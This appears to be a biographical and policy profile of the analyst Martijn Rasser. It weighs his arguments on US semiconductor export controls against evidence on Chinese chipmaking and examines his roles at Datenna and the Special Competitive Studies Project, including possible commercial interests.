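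He also doubted that the chip controls could serve as a model for every field, because chokepoints like chipmaking equipment are rare. Scientists were pursuing 12 ways to build the basic unit of a quantum computer, so early controls might cut off promising research. The equipment for biotechnology was cheap and widely available. For AI, he wanted rules requiring cloud companies to check who was renting their chips.

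His recommendations to Congress were mostly about the staff and powers needed to run export controls:

- Give BIS a larger role in protecting American technology supply chains.
- Make the Commerce Department a member of the intelligence community, with its own analysts to study, among other things, the long-term economic effects of controls.
- Give the department more money and staff.
- Create a corps of diplomats who understand technology.
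- Appoint a special envoy for export controls.
- Promote an alliance of technologically advanced democracies.

The list of example members for the alliance had 14 countries. It added Finland, India, Israel and Sweden to the ten in his 2020 proposal but still left out Taiwan. In the transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), Rasser appears to ask for a stronger Department of Defense. This is a slip, since the measures he then lists all concern the Department of Commerce, as in his written text.

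Cordell Hull, who had led BIS as acting under secretary in 2019 and 2020, disagreed about the new regime. In his own *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Hull (2023) wanted the United States to work with other countries where possible and act alone where necessary. His example of acting alone was the use of the foreign direct product rule against the Chinese company Huawei. He recalled that American firms held more than 90 per cent of the relevant equipment market, so nobody could easily replace them. In other cases he preferred small groups of countries formed around one technology. He thought allies disagreed too much about China for a body that needed consensus, and recent remarks by the French president had made him more doubtful.

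Rasser answered that his alliance would have a core group and bring in other countries issue by issue. Members would also cooperate on research and investment, which would give them something in return for lost exports. This brought him closer to Hull's position than the written statements suggest, though he still wanted a permanent body. So far Hull's forecast has been more accurate. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* describes how Japan and the Netherlands control chipmaking equipment through their own national rules, alongside an older regime that Russia can block.

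In *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), Emily Kilcrease, a former colleague of Rasser's at CNAS, focused instead on Chinese investment in America and American investment in China. At the hearing, she wanted controls on "smart money", investment that brings management expertise, because China already has plenty of capital. She supported Rasser's proposal for technology envoys, but called India the test of whether any new group could work, because it was too capable to leave out but hard to bring in.

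Rasser told the commissioners that selling China ordinary American products could be useful, because Chinese firms would then have less reason to develop their own and would stay dependent for longer. When a commissioner asked about sensitive technologies, he was "hard pressed" to name one worth trading. He thus accepted that restrictions encourage China to develop substitutes, but thought they were still justified for the most sensitive goods.

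### Have controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Controls do seem to make Chinese companies try harder, but China still produces few advanced AI chips. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on effort, from a 2007 American rule on goods with possible military uses. BIS had planned to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's research spending rose by 49.1 per cent relative to the second's, and its patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products applied for more than four times as many related patents, though from a very low base.

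This is good evidence that controls can encourage innovation in the country they target, but it doesn't cover the October 2022 controls. The data end in 2013, and the 2007 rule applied when exporters knew, or should have known, that goods were for military use. When Liu and colleagues matched similar firms more closely, the rise in patents remained statistically significant, but the rise in research spending did not. They leave open whether the patents led to lasting productivity gains. In a 2026 conference paper on Chinese technology firms under American controls, Xiong and Chen argue that patenting surged while economic returns and technical independence remained limited.

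Production estimates support Rasser and Wolf's position. IAPS expects China to make only 1–2 per cent as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies do. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia. The first estimate compares numbers of chips and the second compares computing power, but both put China far behind.

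The October 2022 controls account for only part of China's difficulties in chipmaking. Its most serious handicap is the lack of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, whose sale to China the Dutch government has blocked since 2019. Rasser recommended this kind of control, made with an ally's agreement, in 2020.

The 2022 controls also failed to freeze Chinese technology at the intended level. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, sold 7-nanometre chips that year, which it made on older machines by exposing each critical layer several times. According to the American Enterprise Institute paper, SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50 per cent more than Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's, and as few as 20 per cent of the chips may work. The paper still forecasts that China's machines will be able to produce the 1.6 million chip components that Huawei wants in 2026. Most of Huawei's 2025 AI chips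 used components that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect, so Huawei's output from now on will be a better measure of what China can do alone.

Chinese firms have gained customers at home. Nvidia's chief executive told AP that his company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). By July 2026, Chinese-made AI chips had passed 50 per cent, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Controls can therefore create a protected market for local manufacturers, whose sales then pay for further development. The local chips may still be worse than the best alternatives, which customers could no longer get.

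In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began to consider each application separately, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chinese purchases did not recover, which suggests that dependence is not easy to restore. Officials in Beijing told companies not to buy unless necessary, and in July an American official said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

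By November BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that exporters had asked to send to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China that month anyway, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. The applications suggest that Chinese companies still wanted foreign chips and that their own government was keeping them from buying. Beijing's policy of self-reliance is older than the October 2022 controls, so the controls can't be the only cause of its refusal to buy. The refusal does show, however, that lifting a control may not undo the effort to replace American products. The easing covered chips but not chipmaking equipment, so it didn't test the chokepoint on which Rasser and Wolf had relied most.

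## Work at Datenna and the Special Competitive Studies Project since 2023

Rasser had worked for Datenna for only a few days when he testified about export controls in April 2023. The Dutch company specialises in open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public sources such as company registers, patents and tenders. Its customers are mainly governments deciding whether to let Chinese organisations buy sensitive products or invest in sensitive businesses.

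### What Datenna sells

Jaap van Etten, Datenna's chief executive, co-founded the company in Eindhoven in 2017. He had worked on science and technology in Beijing for ten years, much of that time as an attaché at the Dutch embassy. In the South China Morning Post's *The Dutch software company that could shape EU-China relations for decades*, he recalled that people collecting data by hand couldn't keep up with China's development. He knew software engineering and had worked with a search engine company. Datenna's product is in effect a search engine for information on Chinese organisations.

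Datenna first copies Chinese-language records, including company registers, tenders, patent filings and research grants. Many are on obscure local websites, and in Datenna's *Answering Governments’ Toughest Intelligence Questions* van Etten likens the collecting software to "10,000 mini apps". Other programs then work out which records concern the same organisation, which is difficult because a firm may use its full legal name in a register and an abbreviation in a tender. The result is a graph, or network, in which each point is a company, institute or person and each line is a shareholding, contract or shared director that links two of them. Datenna says the graph contains more than 50 million entities. Customers can open the original document behind each link.

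Datenna's research on the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 shows how the company traces links between civilian institutes and the military. In early 2025, *Newsweek* reported that the balloon had carried American technology, and cited a Chinese patent for similar equipment. Datenna looked up the patent's owner, an aerospace institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and found that it had filed dozens of other patents, some for drone communications and radar. Procurement records showed that the institute had also worked for two military bodies, the Academy of Military Sciences and the former Strategic Support Force, developing software that uses geographical data. These ties would give an official a reason to refuse to license radar parts for the institute, even though it is formally civilian.

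The procurement records are strong evidence that the institute works for the military. The evidence linking it to the balloon is weaker, because the patent shows only that the institute designed something like the balloon's equipment, and another organisation may have built the balloon.

The connection would not have appeared in a shareholder register, because the military can give an institute work without owning it. Van Etten therefore thinks governments focus too much on ownership. A private company with no state shareholders may still receive money under military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations.

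Datenna's *Blacklisted defense conglomerate AVIC retains influence in US aviation industry* (2022) describes how AVIC, a Chinese state-owned defence group, bought the Alabama engine maker Continental through a subsidiary in 2011. In 2020 the US government barred Americans from holding AVIC shares, but AVIC still owned Continental two years later. The sale was never secret. In such cases Datenna mostly saves officials the trouble of finding and connecting public facts.

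China can hide or falsify records, and van Etten assumes that it sometimes does. Datenna compares sources to catch this, but several databases may repeat the same false company filing. More fundamentally, patents and tenders show what an organisation is trying to do, but seldom how well its product works. Rasser's case for export controls depends on how long China would need to replace a foreign machine. Datenna's records can help identify who is working on a replacement, but they can't show how many usable chips it would produce.

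### Rasser's posts at Datenna

Rasser was managing director for the United States from April 2023 to February 2025, according to Stackforce, and ran an office in Alexandria, Virginia, close to the Pentagon. Van Etten wrote in a farewell message that the American business had "existed only on paper" when Rasser arrived, and credited him with building it and gaining access to the national security agencies. A chief executive's farewell message is bound to be generous, and this one includes no sales figures or customer names.

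Stackforce also lists him as chief revenue officer from October 2023 to September 2024 and as chief strategy officer after that. SCSP mentions the strategy post, which covered partnerships and new markets, but not the revenue post. If the Stackforce profile is right, Rasser was probably in charge of Datenna's sales for about a year, as well as running its American office.

### The December 2024 controls

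On 2 December 2024, the Biden administration restricted exports to 140 more companies, most of them Chinese, and tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In the Reuters report *Chinese chip firms say they can withstand new US export curbs*, published the next day, Baptista and Yang (2024) quoted Rasser as saying that the controls targeted the "weakest spot" in China's chip industry, its heavy reliance on foreign equipment.

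He had made this argument with Kevin Wolf in 2022. Specialists disagreed about whether the new rules would do much damage, though few would dispute that equipment was the weak spot. Chinese companies had been stockpiling, and China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose by a third in the first nine months of 2024, to $24.12 billion. Jeff Koch of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Reuters that the new rules would disrupt Chinese progress no more than the existing ones did. Welch and Schneider (2024) suggested in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that stockpiling had already made the rules partly obsolete. The list also left out ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of memory chips.

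Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies took a view closer to Rasser's, expecting the controls to cut the Chinese chip industry's capital spending by $10 billion in 2025. A stockpile only delays the effect of an equipment ban, because machines wear out and need parts, so the two sides could both be right over different periods. Rasser did not specify a period in his short published comment.

The controls gave Chinese buyers another reason to choose local suppliers. Empyrean, a chip-design software company on the list, promised to speed up its work on Chinese replacements. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that companies using older kinds of chips were also buying Chinese ones, partly as insurance against future controls and partly because of government pressure and better local products. Rasser and Wolf had warned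 in 2022 that China might try to dominate the market for older chips, and it now has about half the world's capacity to make them.

### The commercial interest

Datenna stood to gain from the policies Rasser was commenting on. Each new export control gives officials more Chinese buyers to check, and Datenna sells them information for these checks. In the week of the December 2024 announcement, Datenna advertised its platform as a way for regulators to "craft tailored export control policies". It also publicised Rasser's comment to Reuters in a post that ended with a link to its website. Reuters gave his job title and described Datenna as a data company focused on Chinese technology, but didn't mention that Datenna's customers included governments applying such controls.

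The same interest bears on his 2023 call for a better-funded Commerce Department, the kind of agency that might buy Datenna's product.

Rasser called for joint controls on chipmaking machines in 2019 and defended the American ones in 2022, before he joined Datenna, so his work there does not explain where his views came from. There is also no sign that he changed his mind there. But the managing director of a company that sells to the officials who run export controls has little reason to dwell on controls that fail. His public work also became much shorter. Readers have to take a two-word quotation in a news story largely on trust, whereas they could check the evidence in the CNAS reports.

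In late 2024 Rasser told the podcast *Navigating Noise* that quantum computing and biotechnology were the two most dangerous areas of Chinese progress. According to a summary of the conversation by its host, Jonathan Teubner, which Datenna shared, a Chinese quantum computer might break the encryption that protects sensitive data, and China was willing to use biotechnology in ways that the United States and its allies would not.

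The first danger is real but partly avoidable. In August 2024 the US standards agency published encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Data protected by them should be much safer than data that was encrypted with older methods and that an adversary has already copied. The claim about biotechnology is harder to judge. After the best-known Chinese breach of research ethics, the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent the scientist to prison. The case is weak evidence about secret military research, but it makes it harder to treat one scientist's conduct as national policy. Rasser's alarm about both fields didn't necessarily mean he wanted chip-style controls on them, since he had told the commission in 2023 that such controls would probably work less well there.

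### The move to SCSP

Rasser moved to SCSP in March 2025. Eric Schmidt founded it in October 2021 as a bipartisan non-profit and funds it through his philanthropy. SCSP says its purpose is to recommend ways to strengthen American competitiveness as AI and other technologies change the economy, society and national security.

SCSP grew out of the NSCAI, the AI commission that Schmidt had chaired, and opened the month the commission closed. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. At least 11 other SCSP staff members worked for the commission, and its former vice chair, Robert Work, is on SCSP's board of advisers. Congress had appointed most of the commission's members. SCSP continues much of the commission's work without that public mandate, and Schmidt, its founder, invests in AI companies.

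Rasser already had ties to this group through Schmidt's funding of *Common Code* and Work's foreword to his 2019 report. Datenna also had ties to it as a sponsor of SCSP's 2024 AI exhibition in Washington, where van Etten gave the first public demonstration of the platform.

His exact title at SCSP in 2025 is uncertain. Stackforce lists him as a senior adviser from March to December, and his Bluesky profile still used that title in November. The think tank ITIF calls him SCSP's senior director for economy. ITIF's page lists a June 2025 panel as his latest event, so that title may date from around then. He could have been a senior adviser by rank while running SCSP's work on the economy, but neither SCSP nor Stackforce mentions the senior director title. According to Stackforce, he was promoted to vice president for technology leadership in December 2025. SCSP still listed him in that post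 in August 2026.

### What he said in 2025

Rasser published little signed work during his time at SCSP, and most of his recorded views from 2025 are in short posts on Bluesky, a social network. These posts are mainly about supply chains and industry. His posts up to November 2025 don't discuss the risks of advanced AI or whether Nvidia should sell its chips to China.

Rasser took part in ITIF's panel *Defending US Technology Leadership From Non-Tariff Attacks* on 10 June 2025. "Non-tariff attacks" refers to foreign measures other than tariffs that put American technology companies at a disadvantage. Americans who use the term often mean European competition rules and digital taxes. ITIF's summary doesn't give the speakers' positions. The subject is awkward for anyone who wants an alliance of democracies, because many of the governments accused of these attacks would be members. Those governments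 would reply that they are regulating large companies regardless of nationality, and the EU's main law on dominant digital platforms also covers ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

In September Rasser returned from Britain "more bullish than ever" about its technology cooperation with the United States. The two countries had just signed an agreement on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. In December the United States suspended work on the agreement because of unrelated trade disputes. Disputes between allies had also been the main obstacle to his plans at CNAS.

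On 9 October China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. Rasser wrote the same day that opening mines elsewhere was only a "short-term fix". He wanted money for new materials that would make rare earths unnecessary, so that losing access to them would do no harm. But a new material often takes more than a decade to get from the laboratory to mass production, and existing magnets without rare earths are generally weaker. China's hold is also strongest in refining and magnet-making, which other countries could rebuild sooner. Rasser was in effect recommending indigenization for the United States, although he and Wolf had doubted in 2022 that China could achieve it in chips through determination and money.

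A month later he accused the Dutch government of having "caved" and called the result a "big win for Beijing". He was almost certainly referring to the dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, though he didn't name it. In September the Dutch government had issued an order giving itself powers over the company, fearing that its owner would move technology and production to China. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of simple, cheap chips. By the time Rasser wrote, the Dutch were preparing to suspend the order in return for renewed supplies. They suspended it on 19 November.

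Beijing did show that it could make a European government retreat. However, a Dutch court had separately removed Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, and that decision stayed in force. The Dutch also had to weigh the principle against the risk that car factories would close within weeks. The episode matters for Rasser's wider argument because it shows that China has chokepoints of its own, even in products that need no advanced technology.

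In an article on American shipbuilding that November, Rasser and Wendy Anderson called the industry a strategic liability. They argued that the country couldn't rebuild its industrial base at scale without robots and AI, which would change shipyard jobs and create skilled workers rather than replace them. The United States builds well under 1 per cent of the world's commercial ships and China more than half, so American yards would need to become far more productive to catch up. But robots pay for themselves most easily in yards that build many similar ships. American yards have few commercial orders, and the navy often changes designs during construction. Automation would do little about either problem unless the government also provided steady orders.

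On 27 October, Rasser had announced another project on work and automation, the NVIDIA-SCSP Task Force on AI and the Future of Work. He expected it to help keep the American workforce the most innovative in the world. Nvidia has practical knowledge of how companies use AI, but it is a poor judge of whether AI will put people out of work because it profits when companies buy more AI. The partnership also tied Rasser's employer to a company that was campaigning against limits on its chip sales to China, whereas Datenna had stood to gain from such limits.
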